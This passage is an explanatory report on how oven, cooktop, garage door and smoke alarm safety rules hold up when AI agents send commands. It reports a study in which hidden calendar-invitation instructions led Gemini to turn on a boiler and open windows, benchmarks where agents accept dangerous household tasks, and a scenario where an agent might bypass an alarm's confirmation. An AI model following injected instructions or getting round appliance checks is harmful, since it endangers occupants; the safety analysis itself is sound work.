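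An agent connected through SmartThings may get less information than the owner sees in the app. In *Samsung Oven/Range and Cooktop Burner Device Status*, the owner of a double oven reports that the app showed both ovens and every burner, but the programming interface showed only one oven and no burners. An agent checking that everything was off before a family left home could miss a lit burner.

LG also makes the remote control status of its ovens read-only, although software may send commands to preheat, start and stop. LG's *Cooktop* has the same read-only status for cooktops and lets software set a burner's power level on a few models.

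A read-only status prevents an agent from giving itself permission, but it doesn't show how old the permission is. On an oven that follows UL's current rule, the permission could date from last year. A careful agent could recreate the old door check in software. If the oven reports each time the door opens or closes, the agent could note when a person last enabled remote start and ask for a new check if the door has opened since. This would work only if the agent received door reports continuously, because it could miss an opening while disconnected.

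### Matter's cooktops that only turn off

The Matter protocol builds some of the restrictions on cooktops into its commands. The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter Device Library Specification R1.4.2* (2025) requires every cooktop to have an on/off function with a feature called OffOnly, which means the cooktop accepts "off" but not "on". The on/off function is optional for individual burners, but if present it must also be off-only. The stated reason is safety requirements.

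The specification describes a stricter rule in some regions for cooktops that don't use induction. Software may only turn off the whole cooktop or read its temperature setting. A gas cooktop therefore appears in Matter as a single device with no separate burners, so an agent can't turn off one burner and leave another on. According to the specification, the remote "off" is for people who realize after leaving home that the cooktop is still on.

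Matter also requires software to set the burners it can control to a level, such as medium, rather than a temperature in degrees. The Alliance reasons that a person is usually watching the food, and that the surface may be far above 100°C while the water in an open pot stays at boiling point. The rule suits ordinary cooking but not the closed-loop induction cooktops in UL's exception, because an agent using Matter couldn't set such a burner to 180°C.

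The section on burners doesn't specify what should happen if software sets a level on a burner that is off. Under UL's exception, the burner would have to stay off. Google's device language is more permissive than Matter's. The sample cooktop in Google's developer guide has a start and stop function, so the cooktop itself has to block a remote start.

Matter mostly leaves the limits for ovens to manufacturers. An oven may reject commands or keep settings read-only to comply with local rules. Matter's oven section has no equivalent of Home Connect's remote start status, so an agent may learn that it lacks permission only when the oven rejects its command.

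### One refused command, message by message

In this example, an agent is preparing dinner with a Home Connect oven, and nobody has pressed Remote Start. The messages below follow Home Connect's guides for programmers, *Quickstart* and *General*.

1. Some months earlier, the owner logged in to Home Connect and gave the agent's software access to the oven. Home Connect issued an access token, a string of characters that the software attaches to every request.
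2. At 6:15 p.m., the software asks for a list of the owner's appliances. The reply includes an identifying code for the oven.
3. The software sends a request to make preheating the oven's active program, with a temperature of 200°C and a duration of 15 minutes. Home Connect recommends at least 10 minutes, and longer than the oven needs to heat up.
4. The reply is an error: remote start disabled. If the command had succeeded, the reply would have been the code 204, which means success with nothing to add.
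5. The agent passes the error on to the owner, as Home Connect's terms require, and asks for somebody to press the button.
6. Someone at home takes a baking tray out of the oven, closes the door and presses Remote Start. The status changes to true.
7. The software sends the command again and gets code 204. It then reads the oven's operating state to confirm that the program is running, as Home Connect advises, because something may go wrong during the start.

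A better program would have read the status before sending the command and asked for help at once. It would still need to handle a refusal, because the permission could end between the status check and the command.

Step 7 matters because an agent can receive a success reply when the appliance has done nothing. In the forum thread *Home Connect integration does not work*, the owner of a Bosch dishwasher sent a start command through SmartThings. The platform returned "200 OK", but the program didn't start. The reply may have meant only that the platform had accepted the request. An agent that relied on it would tell the family that the dishes were being washed. The same mistake would be dangerous with a command to turn off an oven.

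If the command had gone through Alexa, the manufacturer's software would have sent Amazon an error from a standard list in Amazon's *Alexa.Cooking.ErrorResponse Interface 3*, last updated in November 2023. Alexa tells the customer the type of error but not the accompanying message, which is for the software. The types differ in whether an agent can solve the problem by itself:

| Type of error | Meaning | What would solve it |
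|---|---|---|
| REMOTE_START_DISABLED | Someone has to enable remote cooking again | A person at the appliance, if it has a local enable |
| CHILD_LOCK | The child lock is on | Usually a person |
| DOOR_OPEN | The door is open | Usually a person |
| DOOR_CLOSED_TOO_LONG | Nobody has opened and closed the door recently, so the appliance is probably empty | A person putting food in |
| COOK_DURATION_TOO_LONG | The requested time is too long to be safe | Software, by asking for less time |

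Amazon's rule about a door that has been closed too long is almost the reverse of UL's old rule for ovens. Amazon takes a recent opening to mean that somebody has probably put food in, whereas UL cancelled the permission after an opening because somebody might have put in a plastic tray. Amazon's rule makes sense for a microwave, which people shouldn't run empty, but it suits ovens less well because people normally preheat them empty.

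When a requested cooking time is too long, the error includes the maximum the appliance allows, so an agent can correct its request immediately. In Amazon's example, the maximum is two hours. An agent with a six-hour recipe might then send three two-hour commands. Each would be within the limit, so the appliance would detect the excess only if it tracked the total cooking time.

Agents may also repeat a refused command. Home Connect limits each program to five starts a minute per account and blocks a program for ten minutes after ten errors in a row within ten minutes. An agent retrying once a minute would make about ten attempts every 20 minutes, or 240 in an eight-hour night.

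An agent's repeated attempts to start an oven are harmless while remote start is off. But if someone presses the remote start button at breakfast to prepare the oven for lunch, the next retry of last night's dinner command could start it at once. A garage door opener avoids this by locking itself after two failed attempts, whereas Home Connect's limits seem mainly intended to protect its servers. An agent's developer can easily prevent the problem by giving each command an expiry time.

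### Spoken codes for garage doors

Voice assistants restrict garage doors more than ovens, but mainly for opening. Alexa's function for opening a garage door is off by default, according to *Why can't I use the Alexa app to unlock the garage door*, a help page from Meross, which makes door controllers. To turn on opening by voice, an owner has to choose a four-digit code, which Alexa then asks for each time. Alexa disables the function after three wrong codes in a row, so someone guessing at random has about a 0.03 percent chance of finding the right code among the 10,000 possible ones.

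Wyze, which makes another controller, has customers set up a similar code to open the garage through Alexa. The security company Alarm.com classes opening as a "secure command". *Alarm.com Skill Interact with garage doors through Amazon Alexa* includes a PIN in its example for opening the door but not in its example for closing several doors.

Google Assistant can ask for a code too. *Enable PIN Protected Devices for Google Assistant*, by the home hub maker Homey, explains how owners choose which locks, alarms and garage doors need one. Gemini has been stricter, at least on some devices. In *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, the user ElPell reported that when Gemini became the default assistant on the Pixel Watch, it would no longer open the garage and suggested the Google Home app instead. In another thread, *Garage Door & Google Assistant / Gemini*, a user reports that the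 assistant closes the door when asked but won't open it. These are individual complaints, and Google may have changed this behavior since.

The codes guard against burglary when the door opens. They fit fairly well with UL 325's protections against injury when the door closes, even though different organizations designed the two.

But only the voice assistant requires the code, so an agent that reaches the same garage door opener through a home hub or a simple relay may never have to give one. If an owner tells an agent the code so that it can let in a delivery, the code no longer shows that a person asked for the door to open.

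### The boiler that Gemini switched on

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) tested whether outsiders could make Gemini do things its user hadn't requested. The researchers used the public versions of Google's assistants and hid instructions in ordinary material that Gemini would read for a user, such as a calendar invitation. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions contained in text that it should only read.

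In the home experiments, Gemini turned on a boiler, opened windows and switched on lights through Google Home during ordinary conversations in which the user hadn't mentioned these devices. Gemini sent valid commands from the user's own account, so cryptographic checks like those in Annex U of the IEC standard would not have stopped them.

The researchers rated the operational impact of manipulating appliances as minor, because the user could reverse it "with no special effort". They were more worried about the attacks as a whole, which also included stealing data and streaming video of the user. They rated 73 percent of the threats they analyzed as high or critical risk. They reported their findings to Google, which introduced specific defenses. They judged that defenses could reduce the risks to between very low and medium.

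The "minor" rating is reasonable for a light, and mostly for a boiler, which has its own limit control, but only if somebody notices what the device has done. A window that opens while the family is on vacation could let in rain or a burglar, and windows are not on the lists of devices that need a spoken code, which cover locks, alarms and garage doors.

The boiler was also easy to attack under the appliance standards. If it was an electric storage water heater, which some countries call a boiler, Part 1 lists it among the appliances that need no manual setting before remote operation. The same command would have turned on an old fan heater on a smart plug, but it would not have started a Home Connect oven unless somebody had recently pressed Remote Start.

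### How often models choose a dangerous action

The boiler study showed that an attacker could cause a wrong command, but it did not measure how often assistants send one without an attacker. SafeAgentBench, a test of language models that plan actions for household robots, comes closer to measuring this. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of research on robot safety, the test has 750 tasks covering ten kinds of hazard. Some tasks are plainly dangerous, such as an instruction to put bread on the stove and turn it on, while others describe the danger more abstractly.

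Of the eight agents tested, the most cautious rejected only 10 percent of the explicitly dangerous tasks. The test dates from late 2024, so the models are about two years old, and current ones would probably reject more. The figure also doesn't measure how often harm would result, since an agent may accept a dangerous task and then fail to carry it out. According to the survey, many agents can recognize a hazard but don't take it into account when they plan.

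The result applies only partly to an assistant that sends commands over a network. A cooktop that follows Matter would ignore a command to turn on, even if the agent had planned badly. But a robot could turn the knob itself. The cooktop would treat this as a person cooking, so the rules for remote operation would not apply.

*SafeToolBench* (2025) tested whether language models can spot a dangerous request before they use a tool. The models made more errors on requests about the home than on those about any other area, including banking and health care. They had trouble with subtle dangers such as abnormal temperature settings. A request to transfer someone's savings to a stranger looks suspicious by itself, but a temperature of 35°C is dangerous only in some places, such as a baby's bedroom.

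The researchers also built a method that makes a model look for risks in the user's request, in the tool and in the combination of the two. They tested it with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that is now well out of date. These are its scores, out of 100, on requests that involved a single app:

| What the model considered | All risks | Physical injury |
|---|---|---|
| Request, tool and combination | 80.7 | 72.1 |
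| Tool and combination only | 62.8 | 37.0 |
| Request and combination only | 61.7 | 37.4 |
| Request and tool only | 65.7 | 39.5 |

Leaving out any one part nearly halved the score for physical injury. This is roughly what one would expect for appliances, because a harmless request like "Make it warmer" and a useful tool like a heater can be dangerous together if there is a blanket on the heater. The exact scores matter less now, because newer models may find more of these risks without a special method.

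Researchers often avoid dangerous appliances when they test agents in a real system. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, from October 2026, used open models with a Home Assistant setup that mixed simulated devices with real ones, such as a smart light. The researchers wrote the agents' tools by hand to reduce the harm from mistakes and prompt injection, and the owner could withdraw access instantly. They also left out critical devices to limit risk. This was sensible, but the tests therefore can't show how often an agent would wrongly start an oven.

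Even a low error rate could matter when many homes use the same assistant. If *n* homes each send one heater command a day, and a fraction *q* of those commands are mistakes, the number of mistaken commands each day is

*N* = *nq*.

To use invented numbers, if AI assistants in a million homes each sent one command a day to a heater, and one command in 100,000 was a mistake, there would be ten mistakes a day. Most would only waste electricity, because most heaters have nothing lying on them. But a software update that raised the mistake rate would affect all the homes at once, whereas people who operate heaters by phone mostly make mistakes independently.

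A model can also make a dangerous choice because it lacks information. *From Ideal to Real* (2026) looked for unsafe situations in smart homes by using GPT-4, an older model than GPT-4o, to imitate a resident. The researchers told the model that it had just woken up in a room with seven devices, including a heater, a window and a coffee machine. To make the room comfortable, it had to set each device to on or off and give a reason. They designed the prompt to include sensor readings such as the temperature, and the home could be in sleep, away or home mode. A newer model would probably use this information better, but the information still wouldn't show whether a towel had fallen on the heater.

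## What the rules assume about who gives the command

The IEC's 2024 standard for ovens and hobs describes remote operation as "commands initiated by the user out of sight of the appliance". An agent that decides by itself to preheat an oven doesn't fit this description well, though the general IEC definition clearly covers it. A bigger problem is that several rules protect people only if whoever sends the command knows what is in the appliance, gives up after a few failures, or wanted that particular appliance to start. An agent might meet none of these conditions.

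### Who counts as "the user"

The phrase comes from Note 101 to clause 3.11.5, which CENELEC's draft of Part 2-6 reproduces. If a user asks an agent to have dinner ready at seven and the agent starts the oven at 6:20, the user arguably initiated that command by setting the goal and giving the agent access to the oven. But one could also argue that the agent initiated it, because the user asked only for dinner.

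On the narrower reading, the agent's command isn't remote operation, so the rules on the manual setting and the running time don't apply to it. Someone would then have to enable an oven by hand before its owner could start it by phone, but software could start it unprompted without that step. The committee is very unlikely to have intended this.

The rest of the text supports the broader reading. Part 1 defines remote operation by how the command travels, and the "entity" at the other end may be a product or service. Part 2-6 adds notes to that definition without replacing it. Its definition of remote automatic regulation systems for hobs doesn't name a sender either. Note 101 was probably meant to separate heating from harmless functions such as dimming the display. "The user" may just have been the natural term for the person holding the phone.

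UL 858 also refers to the user, but reading the term narrowly there has the opposite effect. In the text that Intertek reproduces, once someone has enabled remote operation, "the user may repeatedly use remote functions". This clause gives permission, whereas the IEC's note describes which commands are restricted. If an agent isn't the user, its commands fall outside the IEC's restrictions but also lack UL's permission. A laboratory couldn't enforce either result, because the oven receives the same message whether or not the sender counts as the user.

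The October 2025 amendment to Part 1 didn't settle the question. The IEC's previews stop before clause 22, but a longer sample from iTeh Standards lists the amendment's changes to that clause. None changes the rules on the stop switch, the running time, the priority of the appliance's own controls or the manual setting, so the 2020 wording of all four still applies. The definition of remote operation is also unchanged.

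The standards also assume a fairly capable user. The scope of Part 1, in edition 6.1, generally leaves out people whose abilities or lack of experience prevent them from using an appliance safely without supervision or instruction. The 2006 amendment required manuals to tell such people not to use the appliance unless someone responsible for their safety supervises or instructs them. An agent may know everything in the oven's manual but be unable to see the kitchen, so it resembles an expert in one way and an inexperienced user in another. The parts of the standards that were available to read contain no similar sentence about supervising software.

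### What each rule checks

The rules differ in what they check, when they check it and how much they rely on the sender:

| Check | Where it applies | Assumption about the sender |
|---|---|---|
| A hand at the panel, once | Ovens under UL 858 and IEC Part 1 | Knows what is in the oven now, perhaps months later |
| A hand at the burner, each session | Induction cooktops under UL 858 | Knows what is in the pan and how hot it should get |
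| A hand at the hob, each change | Hobs that use the IEC's Note 102 | None, if the person confirming the change looks at the pan |
| A closed door | UL 858 before November 2017; many saunas | None, if someone looked inside before closing it |
| A sensor | Garage doors; some sauna heaters | None |
| A warning before movement | Garage doors | None, but people nearby must notice it and be able to move |
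| A count of failed attempts | Garage doors | May be wrong and may keep trying |
| Nearness | Smoke alarms with phone silencing | Truthfully confirms being near the alarm and having checked for smoke |
| A cryptographic check | Appliances under Annex U | Acts for the owner if the credentials are valid |

The garage door rules fit AI agents best, because the doors' sensors work no matter who sends the command. The oven rules fit worst, because the check they rely on may have been done long ago.

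### Testing the assumptions against an agent

Committees seem to have written most of these rules assuming that a person decides on each command. Timers already fit this assumption less well, because a timer can start an oven while its owner is out. But the owner chose that oven and that hour, usually on the same day and often with the food already inside. An agent may choose the appliance, the hour and the temperature from a request that mentioned none of them. Confirmation at the hob brings a person back into each decision. The IEC's rule for glowing heaters instead bans devices that switch a cold heater on automatically.

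It is also doubtful that **whoever enabled the appliance knows what is in it now**. Suppose there is a chance *p* each day that someone puts something flammable in an unused oven and leaves it there. After *d* days without anyone looking inside, the chance that the oven contains something flammable is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*d*.

If *p* is 1 in 200, an invented figure, the chance is 0.5 percent after one day, 14 percent after 30 days and 45 percent after 120. Regular cooking would keep the chance much lower, because the cook would find the object. A person sending the command may remember putting a tray away, or at least remember that the kitchen was a mess that morning. An agent usually has no such memory, so it depends more on how recent the last check was.

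The rules assume that **someone has read the warning**, and an agent might be more likely than a person to have done so. UL's storage warning is one line in a long manual, which an agent can read in seconds. But the warning is mainly for people who might put things in the oven. If a visitor has left a plastic bowl there, knowing the rule won't tell the agent that the bowl is there. The agent could help by reminding the household of the warning before first using the oven. UL 858 doesn't require phone apps to do this.

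The rules assume that **people nearby can hear an alarm and move**, whoever sends the command. Someone with a walking frame who moves at 1.5 feet a second covers 7.5 feet during a garage door's five-second warning. That is enough to clear the doorway if they react at once, but a toddler may not understand the alarm. A parent closing the door by phone may wait because they know a toddler is playing in the drive. If an agent closes the door several times a day, the alarm would become routine, and people tend to ignore routine alarms.

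There may also be nobody near the appliance. Edition 6.1 has separate sequences of fire-resistance tests for attended and unattended appliances. If an agent can start an appliance in an empty house, it makes sense to test it as unattended, even if buyers used to stay beside it while it ran.

**People send commands more slowly** than agents can. Someone switching on four appliances by phone may have to open four apps, and could notice an error from the first before reaching the last. An agent can send all four commands within a second, and can repeat a failed command all night. The garage door lockout is the only rule in the table based on a count of failures, but the manual resets on induction burners and overheated American heaters also stop a loop of repeated commands.

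The security rules assume that commands from an authenticated account reflect a person's intent. Electropedia's *remote control* (2018), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, describes remote control as a way for "authorized persons" to help, and gives family members, carers, friends and neighbors as examples. Gemini used its user's own account to turn on a boiler, more or less because of a sentence hidden in a calendar invitation. A neighbor with permission to operate the oven wouldn't turn it on for that reason. Authorization works fairly well for people because they also use their judgment about what the owner would want. For an agent, someone has to build that judgment into the model or the software around it.

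### "Have the house ready when I get home at six"

At three in the afternoon, an owner at work sends this message to an agent. The owner's father is at home, asleep upstairs. The garage door has been open since morning, a pan of soup is on the induction cooktop, and somebody has left a plastic container in the oven. An old fan heater in the bedroom is plugged into a smart plug, with its knob set to "high".

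In this example, the oven, cooktop, garage door opener and smoke alarm follow current American rules. The owner enabled remote operation of the oven in March and unattended closing of the garage door last year.

| Time | What the agent tries | Do the rules stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| 5:00 | Turns on the bedroom heater | No. The heater has no remote function, so the rules for connected heaters don't apply. |
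| 5:10 | Closes the garage door | Only if something is in the way. The opener gives its warning first, and locks out the agent after two failed attempts. |
| 5:30 | Preheats the oven to 200°C | No. The permission from March is still active. |
| 5:35 | Heats the soup | Yes. Nobody has switched the burner on by hand. |
| 5:45 | Silences the smoke alarm | Not reliably. The app asks whether the user is near the alarm and has checked for smoke, but the agent may be able to tap "OK". |

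The cooktop is the only appliance that blocks its command outright. The soup was probably the safest thing to heat, but UL's rule for cooktops has to allow for oil as well. The oven turns on and melts the container stored inside, because UL's rule for ovens relies on people not storing things there.

The outcome would depend on the product. A Home Connect oven would not start at 5:30 unless someone had recently pressed Remote Start. The agent might then use a speaker to wake the father and ask him to press the button, and he might press it without opening the door. An oven that follows IEC Part 1 would switch off after its set running time, even if the owner was stuck in traffic until eight and nobody told the agent.

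The smoke alarm is the most serious case. Because the agent has just started the oven, it may conclude that the smoke comes from old grease and that the father would rather sleep. A Nest Protect would not accept the command to silence it unless the phone was nearby, but on other alarms even a temporary hush could shorten the few minutes the father has to get out. The agent should leave the alarm alone, cancel the oven program and call the owner.

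It is also unclear which of these commands the owner "initiated". Heating the bedroom follows fairly naturally from the message, and preheating the oven might, if the family usually bakes on that day. But the owner couldn't have meant the agent to silence an alarm that didn't sound until nearly three hours later. If a general request makes the user the initiator of everything an agent does afterwards, Note 101 covers all five commands, but calling a command user-initiated no longer implies that anyone wanted it.

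### Whether the existing rules are enough

There is a reasonable argument that appliance rules should ignore who or what sends a command. A thermal cut-out has to trip when an oven overheats, and a garage door has to reverse when it hits a child, whatever the cause. Part 1 deals with "reasonably foreseeable hazards", and a manufacturer that connects its oven to Alexa or Gemini would struggle to argue that a mistaken command from an assistant was unforeseeable.

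A special rule for AI would also be easy to evade. An agent can operate a phone app by tapping its buttons, and the oven would receive an ordinary command from the owner's phone. The rule wouldn't cover human mistakes either, such as the stray taps that June blamed for its ovens turning on overnight. A door check would protect against errors by both agents and people.

The opposing argument is that enabling remote operation may not amount to consent to control by an AI agent. Someone who enabled it with one press in 2019 probably expected to preheat the oven from the car. They may since have connected an assistant to control the lights, or an update may have given their old assistant new abilities. That one press still allows the assistant to operate the oven. Connecting the assistant could count as a second act of consent, but perhaps only one member of the household gave it, on a phone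 that nobody else sees. Part 1 requires the oven to show that it is set for remote operation, but not who or what can now operate it.

This disagreement partly depends on what the local enable is for. If it is meant to ensure that the oven is safe to heat, a permission given in 2019 is useless whether a phone or an agent sends the command, and the remedy is a more recent check. But if it is meant to record that the household accepts remote control, it matters that the sender is an agent, because the household may not have agreed to that.

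The first argument is convincing for garage doors, cut-outs and other protections that respond to conditions at the appliance. It is weaker for ovens, because the current UL 858 relies more on what the sender knows. UL could fix most of this by restoring the door check, without mentioning AI.

### Proposals for separate treatment

There appears to be no public proposal from the IEC, UL or the CPSC to treat commands from AI separately. The IEC committee's business plan lists actions for the next three to five years, including new requirements for pet-care appliances and electric clothes hangers, but nothing on commands from AI. CENELEC's mid-2026 account of its appliance work doesn't mention AI. Researchers who study home agents have mostly looked for defenses in the agent's own software.

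Some of the IEC committee's existing work comes close to covering AI agents. It has a working group on household service robots and an advisory group on security and the effects of smart electricity grids. Smart grids raise a similar question because when a grid operator asks appliances to start while power is plentiful, nobody in the house chooses when they run.

Several existing designs could serve as models for a rule. They solve different problems:

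| Design | Shows that a person wanted this command | Shows that the oven is safe to heat |
|---|---|---|
| A button press at the oven for each use | Mostly | Only if the person looks inside |
| Permission that ends when the door opens | No | Mostly, if someone looked before enabling it |
| A label identifying the sender as a person or software | Only if the software is honest | No |
| Approval on the owner's phone | Yes, if only the owner can approve | No |
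| A check that the sender is nearby | No | No, but someone may be there to notice a problem |

A sender label would be cheap to add. Under Annex U, a server can already protect a message *m* and its number *n* with a cryptographic tag. It could include a label *s*, such as "person" or "agent", in the same calculation:

*t* = MAC(*k*, *n* ‖ *s* ‖ *m*).

The oven could then require a recent button press for messages labeled "agent" and record who started it. But the server would have to label messages correctly, and an agent using the owner's phone app would look like a person. Requiring a fingerprint on the phone would make it harder for an agent to pass as the owner, though an owner at the office still couldn't see inside the oven.

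The patent *Remote control system for controlling a domestic appliance* describes a way to check that the sender of a command is nearby. When the remote device sends a command, the appliance plays a particular sound, and it can be controlled only if the device recognizes that sound within a set time. This would block commands from a phone in another town, but not from an agent running on a smart speaker in the kitchen, because the speaker would pick up the sound even if nobody was home.

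### What stricter rules would cost

If pressing a button takes five seconds and a family uses remote start 200 times a year, they spend about 17 minutes a year pressing it. If they decided at the office to preheat the oven, they could do so only if someone was at home to press the button.

Requiring a button press could remove most of the benefit of remote control for someone who can't reach or see the panel. Electropedia mentions help with complicated sequences of operation and with a cooking plate that someone has forgotten to switch off. An agent could provide both at any hour, so the person wouldn't have to wait for a carer. If a rule required a press for every start but still allowed remote "off" commands, the agent could still switch off a forgotten plate, but the person would again need a carer to start dinner.

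The standards give these users little protection. IEC 63008 (2020), the IEC's accessibility standard for appliance controls, covers parts such as doors, handles and touch controls, but not safety or control by app, network, gesture or speech. The safety standards generally leave out people who can't use an appliance safely without help. An oven could therefore meet both kinds of standard and still be unusable for someone who controls their kitchen appliances by voice.

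Part 1 requires the manual setting to be on the appliance itself, so a large switch on a wheelchair or kitchen table wouldn't satisfy it, though that might be a good compromise if the user could see the oven from there. The patent's sound check would be easier for many disabled people, because they would only need a phone in the room. The door check would also take them less effort than pressing a switch for every meal, though someone would have to renew the permission each time the door had been open.

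The IEC committee can settle at least the meaning of "user" fairly quickly by publishing an interpretation sheet, which answers questions about existing wording. In a 2021 sheet, the committee explained in a sentence and a short note that a ban on power supplies in flexible cords didn't apply to detachable ones. It could use another sheet to confirm that a command an agent chooses for itself counts as remote operation.

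Adding a door check or a sender label would need an amendment, not just an interpretation sheet. The full committee meets about every six months, and countries then need time to adopt its changes. Europe also has a long queue, with CENELEC expecting in mid-2026 to publish 121 product standards within a year, 89 of which were still at the public comment stage.
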